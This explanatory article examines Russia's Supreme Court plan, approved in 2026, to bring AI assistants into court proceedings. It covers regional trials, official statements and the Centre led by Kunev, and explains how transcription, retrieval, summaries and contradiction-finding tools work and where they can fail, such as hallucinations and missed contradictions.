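# Russia's Supreme Court and its plan for AI assistants that analyse court evidence

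## What did Russia's chief justice announce?

On 3 September 2026, Igor Krasnov, chairman of the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation, approved the Concept for introducing artificial intelligence (AI) technologies into court proceedings ("the Concept"), according to *В Прикамье оценили внедрение искусственного интеллекта в судопроизводство*, a report from the Perm region by the business news outlet РБК. Under the Concept, AI services are to reach every stage of court work by 2030, including the analysis of evidence. On 5 September, Krasnov told a meeting of chief justices in New Delhi that AI is a tool for judges and that assessing evidence is an act of human judgement.

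The software is an AI assistant, a program built on a language model that summarises, searches, compares or drafts for a judge but has no power to decide. The law and Russian judges' working conditions both affect whether such a program can analyse the evidence in a case while a human still assesses it.

### The court and its chairman

Russia has two branches of courts below the Supreme Court. Courts of general jurisdiction hear criminal cases, family and housing disputes, and many disputes between citizens and the state. Commercial courts hear disputes between businesses, including bankruptcies. Their Russian name, *arbitrazh* courts, is misleading because they are state courts, not private arbitrators. The commercial courts had their own supreme court until 2014. The Supreme Court is now the highest court for both branches and works under a law of 5 February 2014, which it publishes in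 English (Supreme Court of the Russian Federation, 2014). The Constitutional Court, which rules on whether laws agree with the constitution, is separate.

Besides hearing appeals, the Supreme Court explains to lower courts how to interpret the law, through its rulings, reviews of judicial practice and resolutions of its plenum, the assembly of its judges. Russian lawyers call these interpretations the court's "legal positions", and the court expects lower judges to follow them. The new language models are trained on these legal positions.

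Justices of the peace are the lowest level of the general branch and hear minor civil, administrative and criminal cases. Much of their work is routine, such as orders to pay overdue utility bills, which a justice can issue from written documents without a hearing.

Krasnov was Russia's prosecutor general from 2020 until September 2025, when the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, appointed him chairman of the Supreme Court. He has made consistent rulings a main aim of his term, and has complained publicly that lower courts reach different conclusions in similar cases and sometimes contradict the Supreme Court outright.

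### Twenty minutes a case

That complaint appears in Верховный суд РФ's *Доклад Председателя Верховного Суда на итоговом совещании за 2025 год* (2026), the text of the report Krasnov delivered to President Vladimir Putin and fellow judges on 19 February 2026. The report also gives the workload figures behind the AI plan. Russian courts dealt with more than 34 million cases in 2025. Justices of the peace who were actually at work averaged 490 cases each a month. At about 21 working days a month, that is some 23 cases a day, or roughly twenty minutes per case if a justice did nothing else. More than 3,500 posts for justices of the peace and federal judges were vacant at the start of 2026.

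The courts' caseload is extreme, but it was already falling. Krasnov reported almost 23% fewer civil cases than the year before (a drop of 6.8 million) and 33% fewer administrative cases (a drop of 1.7 million). He credited earlier reforms, including a procedure, in force since November 2025, that lets the state collect tax debts from individuals without going to court. Removing whole classes of routine disputes from the courts is therefore a real alternative to handling them faster, and anyone who later credits AI with a lighter load will have to separate its effect from that of the reforms.

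Krasnov also said that a formal approach to high-volume categories of cases is often a direct result of excessive workload. In criminal cases, he said, judges often rubber-stamp extensions of pre-trial detention, even when the investigator's grounds have not changed for a year. He did not blame this on workload, and reading the file faster would not necessarily fix it.

The government's newspaper, Российская газета, has used the blunter term "assembly-line justice". According to its article *Верховный суд утвердил концепцию внедрения ИИ в судопроизводство* (2026), this model has taken shape in a number of regions, where deadlines and performance indicators have pushed aside the substance of the case. The article doesn't attribute the claim to a speaker or name the regions, so it is evidence of how official Russia describes the problem, not of the problem's extent. It also reports that justices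 of the peace heard over 27 million cases in a year, which would be about four fifths of the country's caseload if Krasnov's total is for the same year.

A judge with twenty minutes for a case has good reason to want a summary of the file but very little time to check it, and both facts matter for what Krasnov later proposed. In February, more than six months before New Delhi, he had himself publicly suggested that neural networks (the family of programs that includes language models) could analyse digital evidence, and he told his staff to study the possibility.

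### The speech in New Delhi

India's Supreme Court hosted the BRICS Chief Justices' Forum from 4 to 6 September (LiveLaw, *BRICS Chief Justices' Forum Begins In New Delhi*, 2026). BRICS is a group of large non-Western states that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China and has since grown. Krasnov spoke on the second day.

The fullest press account is *Краснов предложил создать рабочую группу БРИКС по вопросам ИИ в правосудии* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. Krasnov announced a new system, Digital Justice, which is to unite the existing court services, connect them to the state portal where Russians deal with government offices, and use Russian-made technology to bring AI into all stages of proceedings. He said that courts in several regions were trying out four large language models, which are being trained intensively on the Supreme Court's legal positions and on leading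 decisions. He also mentioned a new centre for AI at the Supreme Court and courses that teach judges how the technology works. He proposed a working group and common ethical principles to the other delegations.

Krasnov said that an important task of the neural networks is to make court practice uniform, remove logical contradictions, avoid judicial errors and make justice more predictable, as the state news agency quoted him in РИА Новости's *Российские суды начали применять четыре разные модели ИИ, заявил Краснов* (2026). Seven weeks later he emphasised speed, which was not on that list. AI should save the judge's time and not replace the judge's discretion, he said in the interview reported in Коммерсантъ's *Краснов рассказал, как ИИ может помогать судьям* (2026). These aims differ because making practice uniform requires changing the outcome of some cases, while a tool that only saves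 time would change none.

Krasnov said feedback from judges showed that they were ready to use the tools and saw huge potential in them. Neither agency's report includes a survey or the number of judges. The claim may well be true, given the caseload, but judges' eagerness for help is little evidence of whether the tools are accurate. Krasnov also said that expansion in such a sensitive field requires careful, step-by-step adjustment.

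Krasnov then set limits on AI's role. According to РИА Новости's *Краснов назвал ИИ инструментом в руках судьи, но не субъектом правосудия* (2026), he called AI a tool and a helper, not a judge. He said that deciding the case, assessing the evidence, establishing the truth and applying the law are acts of human judgement, which rests on law, conscience, impartiality and professional experience, "but not on probability".

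This reservation covers nearly everything a judge does in reaching a decision. It expresses a conviction about what judging is, and press accounts of the speech mention no mechanism to enforce it. The Supreme Court's own news item, which has the full text of the speech attached, leaves out the sentence about evidence. It does quote a narrower principle that courts must not delegate the *final* judgement to an algorithm, which Krasnov wanted included in the common BRICS document.

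The narrower version reappeared on 1 December, when РИА Новости's *Технологии ИИ призваны лишь экономить время судей, заявил Краснов* (2026) summarised Krasnov's view: AI saves judges time and effort, while the final decision always stays with a human. Perhaps a news editor simply shortened his words, but the two versions would permit different things. If a program weighed all the evidence and wrote the judgment, and a judge read it through and signed, one could argue that the final decision had stayed with a human, but not that the assessment of the evidence had.

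### What a language model does

Krasnov's remark about probability is a fair description of the technology. A large language model is a program that has learned detailed statistical patterns in which words follow which from an enormous amount of text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next piece (a word or part of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, taking a few hundred steps to produce a paragraph. After "The court finds the defendant", for example, "guilty" will have a high probability, "liable" a lower one and "purple" almost none. Further training on Supreme Court rulings shifts the probabilities, making the output closer to what the Supreme Court would write.

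By producing text word by word, a good model can condense a long contract or find where two statements disagree. The same process can also produce a *hallucination*, a false statement that the model presents as fact. In legal work, the best-known kind is a ruling that does not exist. References to rulings follow a regular form, with a court, a date and a case number, so a model that has processed thousands of them can compose another that looks right in every detail. The process doesn't include checking the reference against a register of real cases, so developers have to add that check separately. In a summary of evidence, a hallucination could be a date that the witness never gave, in a sentence as fluent as the others.

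A model's probabilities are, in the first place, about which words come next. One could object to Krasnov that human judges deal in probability too, since a judge who believes one witness over another has formed a view about what is likely, but that view is about what happened. The likely words often match what probably happened, which is why the tools are useful, but readers can't tell from the text when they don't.

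Russian officials disagree about how serious the risk of AI hallucinations is. A Supreme Court judge believes AI in court work will not hallucinate, the legal agency РАПСИ reported on 29 October in *Логика судебного акта и галлюцинации ИИ* (2026). But the court has drawn up a risk matrix that includes hallucinations, according to Российская газета. Krasnov also assumes that errors will occur. He said in his October interview that if AI offers a legal position with references to court practice, the judge must find the possible mistakes and weigh the recommendation independently, as the broadcaster Vesti reported in *Краснов заявил, что ИИ не должен заменять усмотрение судьи* (Илюхин, 2026). Krasnov's assumption is safer, because training on good rulings makes false references less likely but does not remove the mechanism that produces them.

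### Analysis in the headlines, assessment in the speech

Many Russians will have first learned of the plan from headlines, which give a different impression from the speech. On 15 September the news site АПН reported that AI would almost completely take over the analysis of evidence in court files. Its article, *В РФ искусственный интеллект почти полностью возьмёт на себя анализ доказательств* (2026), relies on the newspaper Kommersant's reading of targets in the Concept. By this account, AI will also look for contradictions in the case materials, summarise the claim briefly for the judge, restate each party's position and build a chronology of events. The technology site CNews went further, stating in the headline of *Через три года готовить судебные акты в российских судах будет ИИ* (2026) that AI would prepare court rulings within three years.

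None of these tasks appears in the court's or the two news agencies' accounts of the New Delhi speech. The summaries of claims and positions come from the Concept, which press coverage has since mixed up with the speech. The words "almost completely" come from one outlet's version of another outlet's version of a list of targets, so they are weak evidence of what the Concept requires.

Krasnov's words also changed as outlets reported them. On the day of the speech, Life.ru published *Нейросеть будет помогать выносить решения российским судам* (2026), with a headline about a neural network that will help courts hand down rulings. The text paraphrased Krasnov as saying that the assessment of evidence and the final verdict "must remain" with a human. Some hours later, Тюлюбаева (2026) presented that sentence as a direct quotation from him in *Судьям помогут нейросети*, on the Vesti site. The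 change is small, but it turns a description of judging into something closer to a rule. The agency's longer quotation is the better guide to what he said.

Read literally, the headlines and the speech are consistent, because they use different words. The press wrote of *analiz* (analysis), which means sorting, summarising and comparing the case materials. Krasnov reserved *otsenka* (assessment) for judges. This is the legal task of deciding whether evidence is relevant, admissible, reliable and sufficient. The official position is coherent as long as AI can analyse evidence without assessing it.

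The search for contradictions shows how hard that may be. Two witnesses might say they saw the same car in the same street, one at nine o'clock and the other at half past nine. If a program lists the discrepancy, it has only compared two statements, and the judge can still decide that the difference is trivial or that one witness is lying. But if the program omits it, perhaps because both witnesses gave approximate times, a judge who works from the list won't consider the discrepancy at all.

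## What is already running, and what is planned by 2030?

The software that Moscow's justices of the peace adopted between 2019 and 2024 did less ambitious work than searching testimony for contradictions. Российская газета, citing the newspaper Санкт-Петербургские ведомости, reports that the justices began making audio and video records of hearings in 2019 and added a system for tracking fines in 2020. They received a document builder in 2021, a voice assistant in 2023, and a system in 2024 that drafts documents in administrative cases and puts people's names into the right grammatical form.

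That last function saves work in Russian, where surname, first name and patronymic all change their endings according to their role in the sentence. Иванов in one line of an order becomes Иванову in the line about sending him a copy, and a clerk who reuses an old template has to correct every instance. A program can do this with fixed rules, and a document builder can assemble a standard ruling from ready-made passages, both without a language model. Российская газета offers the list as proof that courts have used AI for several years. This uses the term loosely, but the 2024 drafting system is a forerunner of the current plan, since it gives the justices who use it a program's text to start from.

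Russia's regions pay for the offices and equipment of justices of the peace, which probably helps explain why the wealthy capital went first. AI Atlas' *Russia*, a University of Oxford overview of criminal justice, also finds AI tools across the country but especially in Moscow. Police, prosecutors and courts use these tools, which include products from NtechLab, a company known for face recognition. Some evidence may therefore have passed through an AI system before a judge or a judge's assistant sees it.

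### Ten regions, then twenty-one

The first phase of the current trials covered ten regions: St Petersburg, Karelia, and the Amur, Vologda, Ulyanovsk, Irkutsk, Leningrad, Tambov, Belgorod and Moscow regions (excluding the city of Moscow). According to Krasnov in Российская газета, the trials free court secretaries from transcribing recordings and let judges analyse cases quickly and check rulings against the Supreme Court's legal positions. The programs have transcribed more than 6,900 hours of audio.

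This is the article's only figure for what the trials produced, and it averages about 690 hours per region. A courtroom that records six hours a day for 21 working days produces 126 hours a month, so the average region in the trial transcribed what five or six such courtrooms record in a month. That is plenty for testing transcription, provided someone compared the transcripts with the recordings, but it is a small test of how the tools cope with a system that handles over 34 million cases a year.

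The figure also has little to do with evidence. It concerns speech recognition, which turns sound into text, and an assistant could transcribe every hearing perfectly but be useless at summarising a file or comparing two statements. Of the three uses Krasnov described, only transcription has a figure.

Press accounts of his New Delhi speech don't name the four large language models he mentioned. Neither РИА Новости nor РАПСИ identifies the suppliers or explains which regions use which model. If outside specialists knew the names, they could test the same models, or at least their general versions, on Russian legal texts and measure how often they make mistakes. Lawyers would also know which companies contributed to the software that processes their clients' files.

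On 2 October, Российская газета reported that a second phase was starting. Eleven regions joined: Udmurtia, Chuvashia, Dagestan, the Altai and Krasnodar territories, the Orenburg, Kemerovo, Ivanovo and Tyumen regions, and Crimea and Sevastopol, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014 and which most states still regard as Ukrainian. This brought the total to 21. The newspaper doesn't explain how the Supreme Court chose them. If the Supreme Court picked courts that were keen to take part, their results would probably look better than an average court's.

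### What a trial would need to measure

None of these accounts of the trials contains an error rate. Transcription errors are usually measured by having a person listen to a sample of recordings and count the wrong, missing and added words. A transcript with a good score can still contain a serious mistake. If the program drops the word "not" from "I did not sign the contract" and gets the rest of the hearing right, it has made only one error in several thousand words, but it has reversed the testimony.

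Testing the search for contradictions takes more effort, and the number of hours processed doesn't show how accurate it is. Experienced lawyers could list the contradictions in files from closed cases, and their lists could be used to count how many the program finds, misses and falsely reports. The missed ones matter most, because nothing prompts the judge to look for them.

Claims about speed need a comparison group because caseloads were already falling for other reasons. If judges in Tambov close cases faster in 2026 than in 2025, the relevant comparison would be with judges in similar regions that had no assistant during the same months.

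The phased introduction makes it easy to compare courts that have the tools with courts that don't. Russia counts 89 regions, including those it has annexed from Ukraine, so 68 are still outside the trials. But all courts are to have access to the AI services by the second quarter of 2027, according to Российская газета, and the comparison will then no longer be possible. The second phase also leaves only six to nine months to find problems before the general release. Some take longer to surface, since an appeal over a misread document comes months after the ruling.

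The plan's success depends on judges using the services, not just having access to them. Parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, reports in *Более 95% судей в России начнут использовать ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) that the target is for more than 95% of judges to use AI regularly by 2030. If use stayed optional in practice, judges could ignore a poor tool and the court could withdraw it. But the target gives the court administration a reason to blame low use on inadequate training, when judges may have found the tool itself inadequate.

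### The Concept and its legal force

The timetable is based on the Concept, which Krasnov approved by order No. 59-П. In *Правосудие в один клик*, an article for the legal publisher Garant, Некрасова (2026) describes the Concept as long and general in character, but very detailed in setting out goals, tasks, principles and lines of work.

Parliament had no part in the order, which limits what the order can do. Under the Russian constitution, judges are independent and answer only to the constitution and federal law. Krasnov can have software installed in every court and give tasks to court staff, but only a statute could change the rules of evidence in the procedural codes or oblige a judge to accept a program's summary.

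Russia's new framework law on AI took effect on 1 September 2026, two days before Krasnov signed. According to AI Atlas, it sets out general principles and leaves particular sectors to later regulation, so criminal proceedings still depend on a patchwork of general laws. РАПСИ reported that Krasnov, speaking in New Delhi, credited timely legal regulation with helping the work on Digital Justice. A law of general principles may well help developers, but it is less useful to a judge who wants to know, for example, what to do when a program's chronology differs from the paper file.

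The Concept describes AI as a tool for helping the judge, not a replacement, and states that "the final decision always remains with a human", according to the text quoted in *Более 95% судей в России будут использовать ИИ как инструмент для работы* (Ананьева, 2026), on the Vesti site. This is the narrower of the two formulas that Krasnov has used. The short version in the December news reports was probably not shortened by an editor, since the court had already put it in writing. The broader promise, that humans will also assess the evidence, has so far come from Krasnov's speech, while the same Vesti report lists analysing evidence among the tasks for neural networks.

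The formula isn't unique to courts, either. АПН reported that Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, has said much the same about officials, who may get suggested decisions from neural networks while a person still makes the choice. That may be enough for an official choosing between three schedules for road repairs, but a judge must first decide which facts to believe.

### From the first filing to the appeal

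CNews reports that the planned services range from filing documents to enforcing the ruling and reviewing it in higher courts. Российская газета reported that citizens are also to get help before a case begins, both with writing applications and with judging their prospects. Help with applications could be valuable to people who can't afford a lawyer, since a claim that lacks a document or names the wrong court can fail before anyone considers its substance.

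Estimating a claim's chances is more delicate. Someone whose employer has withheld wages might enter the facts and be told that such claims rarely succeed. A correct estimate saves the person a wasted fee, but a wrong one may stop them from suing, and then no judge will see the mistake because no case was filed. The warning would also carry more weight than the same estimate from a private website, because it would come from the court system that would decide the claim.

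Once a case is under way, the programs are to prepare records of hearings, which will reduce the secretaries' workload first. Judges are to get the summaries and chronologies described in the September headlines. АПН, citing Kommersant's reading of the Concept, lists two more services for them: a search for precedents and a comparison of the draft ruling with the Supreme Court's legal positions. A judge can check within minutes whether a precedent exists and fits the case, but checking a chronology for missing events means going through the whole file, which the chronology was meant to make unnecessary.

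Including higher courts carries a risk that has received too little attention. An appeal is valuable because different people look at the case again. If a trial judge's assistant leaves a payment out of the chronology, and the appeal judge asks the same assistant for a chronology of the same file, it may well leave out the same payment. Both judges would then have relied on a single reading of the file on that point. Using a different model at each level would reduce this risk, and the court could do so because it is testing four models. None of the press accounts mentions such a plan.

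The budget for the Concept is also unspecified, according to CNews, which cites РБК. Without one, it is hard to judge whether the 2027 date is realistic, since giving every court access means paying for computing power, support staff, and reliable connections in small towns as well as regional capitals. No one can yet compare the cost of the assistants with the cost of filling some of the 3,500 vacant posts.

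### The Centre and its head

The Supreme Court has set up a Centre of Judicial Competence in AI to carry out the Concept. The Centre is also meant to find and apply best practice and to work with universities and the IT industry, according to РИА Новости. Ананьева adds that the Centre is responsible for developing and carrying out digitalisation projects, and that Denis Kunev, a Supreme Court judge, heads it.

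Kunev previously ran the information and analysis department of the Prosecutor General's Office, which Krasnov led until 2025. The choice makes practical sense, because Krasnov needed someone who knew large state data systems. But prosecutors are a party in every criminal trial, and the Centre will help determine how assistants present the prosecution's evidence to judges. A tool could, for instance, be good at finding contradictions in a defendant's statements but poor at detecting that two police reports share the same paragraphs. Kunev's career is a reason to let defence lawyers take part in testing, though it is not evidence that this will happen. Press accounts of the Centre mention universities and industry but not the bar.

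The Centre both carries out the projects and identifies which practices are best, so it will be judging its own work unless someone else measures the results. Universities could do that if they had access to the case files and freedom to publish their findings, but contact with academia doesn't guarantee either.

Krasnov gave the Supreme Court's own institution, the Lebedev Russian State University of Justice, the leading role in training judges. РАПСИ reported that he described the training to the BRICS forum as systematic. AI Atlas, the Oxford overview, records "no mandatory or systemic training" for Russia. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because AI Atlas covers police and prosecutors as well as courts, and the judges' programme may be newer than its entry. The number of judges who have completed a course would be better evidence than Krasnov's description.

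The court also runs a national student competition, "Algorithm of Justice. Second Opinion", which asks entrants to build prototypes of AI software for court proceedings. The title suggests a cautious use of such software, in which the judge reads the file first and the program then looks for what the judge has missed. Most of the services in the Concept work in the other order, since a summary, for example, is useful mainly to someone who hasn't read the file yet.

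### Digital Justice

Digital Justice is meant to give the assistants a system to run in and files to read. Krasnov announced it in New Delhi, then formalised it on 13 November with a second order, No. 73-П, Верховный суд РФ's *Об утверждении Концепции цифровой трансформации судебной системы Российской Федерации* (2026). The order approves a separate concept for the digital transformation of the courts up to 2030. It describes Digital Justice as a state information system with a "digital court case" as its central element.

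In such a system, the electronic file serves as the case file, and courts are to hear cases mainly in electronic form. The parties take part remotely, and courts exchange data directly with state bodies and their databases. This could remove much of the copying and posting of documents. But an agency such as the tax service, which is often a party itself, might supply records straight into the file, and a judge could easily mistake one side's evidence for neutral facts.

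The digital case matters for an AI assistant because a language model can compare only the text it receives. A program that searches for contradictions will miss those in documents that exist only on paper. Российская газета reports that district courts issued more than 50% of their writs of execution electronically in the first half of 2026, according to the Judicial Department, which runs the courts' administration. These writs, which bailiffs need to enforce a ruling, are short, follow a standard form and come from the court itself, so they are far easier to digitise than the contracts, photographs and handwritten receipts that people bring as evidence.

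Under the November order, courts are to use AI to the extent and in the manner laid down in the September Concept. The order adds no new rules for AI. It assigns the organising work to the Judicial Department and two Supreme Court directorates, one for information technology and one for legislation and court practice. Krasnov kept supervision for himself. The Centre is in charge of the AI Concept, so the Supreme Court and the bodies attached to it write both plans, carry them out and check the results.

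Krasnov wants this control to extend to the technology. In New Delhi he argued that no BRICS country's courts should depend on technological platforms that the country does not control, according to the Supreme Court's news item. The Concept gives priority to Russian technology, as Ананьева reported. This is reasonable, because a foreign supplier could cut off a court's software or read its files. But it leaves courts fewer suppliers to choose from, and Russian software makes mistakes too, so a Russian model still needs the same tests even when it runs on a Russian server.

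### Prototypes at a conference

The Supreme Court most recently showed its tools at AI Journey, an annual conference that the bank Sber runs with support from Russian technology companies. РАПСИ's *ВС представил разработки по внедрению ИИ в судопроизводство* (2026) described the court's stand on 1 December, using information from the court's press service. Visitors could see how AI might help citizens who turn to the courts. For judges, the court showed software that works with case materials, searches and analyses the Supreme Court's legal positions, and automates laborious routine tasks.

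Sber develops its own language models, which makes it a plausible supplier, but the report doesn't connect it with any of the four models on trial. The report also gives no test results. A demonstration at a stand is a poor substitute because the exhibitor chooses the example, and almost any assistant will look good on a short, tidy case file. A file of several thousand pages, with bad scans and three versions of the same contract, would be a harder test.

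The press service called the judges' tools prototypes. They may have been newer versions of software already being tested in the regions, where Krasnov says judges can already analyse cases quickly. But if "prototypes" is accurate, the part of the plan most directly concerned with evidence was still at an early stage in December 2026, seven months before the end of the quarter in which every court is to have access.

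## How would an assistant analyse a case file?

Denis Kunev, the head of the AI centre, gave the fullest public description of the tool for large cases at Kazan Digital Week, a technology forum. РАПСИ reported that the tool is for cases in which it is hard to reconstruct the order of events quickly or to compare the parties' positions. It is meant to summarise the arguments and search for contradictions, and it must cite the document and passage for each one. For example, Kunev said the system will alert the judge if two documents have different dates for the performance of an obligation.

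Kunev described the tool's output but not the software that produces it. The court's design is not public, but developers tend to build such tools similarly, so the likely steps are general knowledge.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the court or the press has disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Scans, photographs, hearing audio | Text | Transcription trials in 21 regions; handwriting recognition in St Petersburg |
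| Indexing | Text | Short passages and an index | No details |
| Retrieval | A question and the index | The best-matching passages | Official sources for legal references; no details for case files |
| Writing | Passages and instructions | Summary, positions, chronology | The outputs, but not the method |
| Comparison | Passages or extracted facts | A list of contradictions | A document and passage for every contradiction |

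Following Kunev's example through these steps requires some invented details. Suppose a contractor agreed to install a boiler in a factory by 15 March for 6 million roubles, with a penalty of 0.1% of the price for each day of delay. An acceptance certificate on page 212 of the file, signed by both sides, gives 14 March as the day the boiler started working. In a letter on page 640, the factory's engineer gives the date as 24 March. The contractor owes nothing if the certificate is right, but nine days' penalty, or 54,000 roubles, if the letter is.

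### From paper and sound to text

Unless the parties file electronic documents, the program starts with pictures of pages. Optical character recognition finds the lines of writing in a picture, matches the shapes to characters and outputs text, usually with the position of each word. The position later allows a judge to click on a reference and see the original page.

Numbers are riskier than words. The program can still work out март (March) if a stamp covers one of its letters, but if the stamp covers the first digit of "14", the rest of the date doesn't show whether that digit was a 1 or a 2. In the boiler case, reading 14 as 24 would give both documents the same date, so the contradiction would already be missing from the text the language model received. The same mistake elsewhere in the file could create a false contradiction.

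Even a low error rate matters here. If a program gets 99.5% of characters right, and errors are independent and as common in digits as in letters, the chance that all eight digits of a date such as 14.03.2026 are right is 0.995⁸, or about 96%. About one date in 25 would then contain a wrong digit. Some of these errors would be obvious, such as a date in month 83, but a wrong day usually looks as plausible as the right one.

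Handwriting is harder, and courts in St Petersburg are already trying to process it. They have been testing a system called UNICA-AI since 6 May, according to Piter.tv's *В судах Петербурга начали тестировать искусственный интеллект для подготовки протоколов* (2026), which relays a report from the newspaper Деловой Петербург. Its functions include recognising handwriting, transcribing hearings, analysing requests for parole and "checking evidence". Piter.tv doesn't explain "checking evidence", which could mean anything from confirming that an attachment is present to comparing testimony. AI Atlas reports that all ten regions in the first phase of the trials were testing UNICA-AI. The name refers to the whole system, so it can't be used to identify the language model inside.

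Standard forms are easier to analyse than most case files. According to AI Atlas, courts in the Amur region use a program called NeuroMagis, which takes information from reports of offences, enters it in the court's online system and verifies the person's identity. Each report contains the same kind of information, whereas the file in a contract dispute has no standard layout, and the decisive date may be in the middle of a letter about something else.

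To transcribe a hearing, the program has to recognise the words and also identify who spoke them, which is called diarisation. Diarisation fails most often when people interrupt each other or sit far from the microphone. Suppose the factory's engineer concedes in court that the boiler was running by the 14th, and the program attributes the sentence to the contractor's witness. The words would be correct, but an admission against the factory would look like the contractor's witness supporting the contractor, so it would lose most of its value as evidence.

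Piter.tv notes that such errors persist because courts, including appeal courts, consult the written record of a hearing and not the audio. Maxim Bykovskikh, a lawyer quoted there, expects AI to make the record more reliable, which matters especially when someone changes their testimony. He also wants a person to check the transcript carefully.

Kunev said that work on the record that now takes hours will take minutes. According to the St Petersburg courts' press service, as relayed by AI Atlas, about an hour of transcription work falls to 15 or 20 minutes if someone has already drafted the skeleton of the record. This speed limits checking, because a secretary who finishes the record of a two-hour hearing in 20 minutes can't have listened to the whole recording again. In a separate trial in the Sakhalin region, the program also picks out the key points of the hearing, and the secretary and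 the justice of the peace are to check that the data are complete and correct. To find a key point that the program left out, they would have to remember it or go back to the audio.

### Passages and an index

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The newest models can take in many hundreds of pages, enough for a small case, but the file in a large fraud trial can be far longer. Models also tend to overlook more details as the input grows, so developers usually split the text into passages of a few hundred words and label each with its document and page.

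A second, smaller model then turns each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Its training gives passages with similar meanings similar lists. When a question comes in, the system converts it in the same way and scores every passage against it, often with this formula:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

Here q is the list for the question and p is the list for a passage. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom removes the effect of the lists' overall size. A score near 1 means the passage is close in meaning to the question, while a score near 0 means the two are largely unrelated. The system keeps the highest-scoring passages, perhaps the top twenty. Many systems also run an ordinary word search, because embeddings are poor at telling one contract number or date from another.

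Cutting the text into passages can separate details that belong together. If the words "Boiler No. 2" end one passage and "started on 14 March" begins the next, the passage with the date no longer shows what started. Developers reduce this risk by letting neighbouring passages overlap and repeating the document's title in each one. Tables are more difficult, since a row of figures means little without the column headings, which may be two pages earlier.

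### Searching first, then writing

Developers call the combination of search and writing retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system first finds passages in a chosen collection, and the model then answers from them. CNews lists RAG among the keywords of its article on the Concept. A keyword is weak evidence that the court plans to use RAG, but Kunev's account of how the court will limit hallucinations fits the method. According to РАПСИ, the system is to work with official sources, meaning verified Supreme Court decisions that have taken legal effect.

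Kunev said that a neural network is not a search engine and that it makes up an answer when it can't find one. He added that the centre allows for this risk from the start because such mistakes are especially serious in court. These quoted words are more careful than the agency's report that he believes court AI will not hallucinate.

RAG supplies the search engine that Kunev says the model lacks. With the certificate's text in its input, the model is far more likely to produce "14 March" than any other date. But it still generates its answer word by word, so it can miscopy the date or attach it to the wrong event.

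Kunev also said that a check of the model's legal references must establish whether the cited documents exist, whether the model describes their content accurately, and whether they answer the question. Checking that a document exists is the easiest step to automate. Checking the description is harder, and judging relevance often requires a lawyer.

These checks suit legal sources, because the court can assemble an official collection of its own rulings. But the parties wrote much of the case file, they disagree, and at least one of them may be lying. RAG can show that a claim comes from page 640, but not whether that page is accurate.

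Its other weakness is that the search can miss relevant passages. The engineer's letter might not contain the words "performance" or "completion", only the remark that the workshop finally had heat on the 24th. A search for the date of performance could rank that remark below thirty passages in which lawyers quote the contract. A contradiction also involves two passages. If the search finds each of them 90% of the time, independently, it finds both only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the program misses nearly one contradiction in five before it compares anything.

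### Summaries and chronologies

To summarise a claim, the system gives the model the relevant passages and an instruction, such as to state in one paragraph what the claimant wants and on what grounds. It does the same for each party's position. If the documents are too long, it summarises them one by one and then summarises the summaries. A detail must be kept in every round to reach the judge, and a short remark in a letter about heating can easily be left out in the first.

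To build a chronology, the model extracts events from the passages, each with a date, the people involved and a source, and the program sorts them. It is hard to tell when two passages concern the same person, and Russian grammar makes this harder than in English. "А. Иванова" can be a woman named Ivanova, but it is also the form that a man's name, Ivanov, takes after a word such as "signature". The rest of the sentence usually shows which is meant, but a table cell may not contain a sentence, and the chronology could then merge two people or split one into two. Companies can also be hard to tell apart, since several may share a name and differ only in their tax numbers.

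Models can also invent links between events. Suppose the factory complained about a pump on 12 March and the contractor replaced it on 13 March. A model might well write that the contractor replaced the pump because of the complaint, since stories of this kind usually continue that way. But the contractor may have planned the replacement for weeks. The dates and citations would then be correct, but the invented link would affect the question of who was at fault.

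A chronology can even hide the kind of contradiction that Kunev wants the tool to find. It normally has one line per event, so the boiler's start gets a single date. The model may well use 14 March, from the formal certificate, and leave out the engineer's letter. A judge who read only the chronology would see no dispute about the date. Developers can avoid this by having the program keep every date it finds for an event, with its source, and show them all when they differ.

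### Comparing the two dates

AI Atlas reports that the Supreme Court of the Komi Republic and the Vologda Regional Court already use AI to analyse and compare documents. AI Atlas doesn't describe the method, but two methods are common.

One method is to compare extracted facts. The program turns the certificate into a record (boiler, started, 14 March, page 212) and the letter into another (boiler, started, 24 March, page 640). It then looks for records with the same object and event but different dates. This works well for dates, sums and names, but not for a contradiction that fits no field, as when one witness denies ever meeting the contractor's director and another describes a dinner they both attended.

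For contradictions like that, developers give a language model two passages at a time and have it classify them as contradictory, consistent or unrelated. The difficulty is the number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for a file with n passages. At two passages a page, a file of 3,000 pages has 6,000 passages and about 18 million pairs. If the model raised a false alarm on only one pair in 10,000, the judge would receive some 1,800 false contradictions. In practice, programs compare only passages that seem to concern the same subject. This makes the list of reported contradictions short enough to use, but it again depends on the search, which may never pair the letter about heating with the certificate.

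If everything works, the judge sees a single entry for the start of the boiler, dated 14 March in the certificate on page 212 and 24 March in the letter on page 640. Each reference opens the scanned page, so the judge can rule out a misread digit in seconds. The judge may then find no real conflict, because the contractor ran a test on the 14th and regular heating began ten days later, or may find that the parties backdated the certificate. Kunev said that only the judge determines what the discrepancy means for the dispute, when examining and assessing the evidence. He said the benefit of the tool is that it brings an important detail to a professional's attention in time.

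### Why correct citations don't make a list complete

The rule that every contradiction must come with its document and passage is a strong safeguard against invention, because a judge can expose a false entry by opening two pages. The rule does not help the judge find contradictions that the assistant has omitted.

Engineers use separate measures for these two kinds of error:

precision = correct entries on the list / all entries on the list

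recall = correct entries on the list / all contradictions in the file

Suppose a file contains ten contradictions and the assistant lists six, all real and cited to the right pages. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 60%. A judge who follows every link will find no mistake and may reasonably trust the tool more, even though it missed four contradictions. The benefit Kunev describes depends on recall, but the citations he promises only help the judge check precision.

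Summaries have the same problem. If the second page of the certificate contains a reservation ("subject to replacement of the pump"), a summary could cite the first page correctly and still give the wrong impression. A partial remedy would be to have the program list the pages it couldn't process and the documents it didn't use. In the boiler case, an entry such as "letter, page 640: not used" would show the judge which document to check. The public descriptions of the court's tool don't mention such a list.

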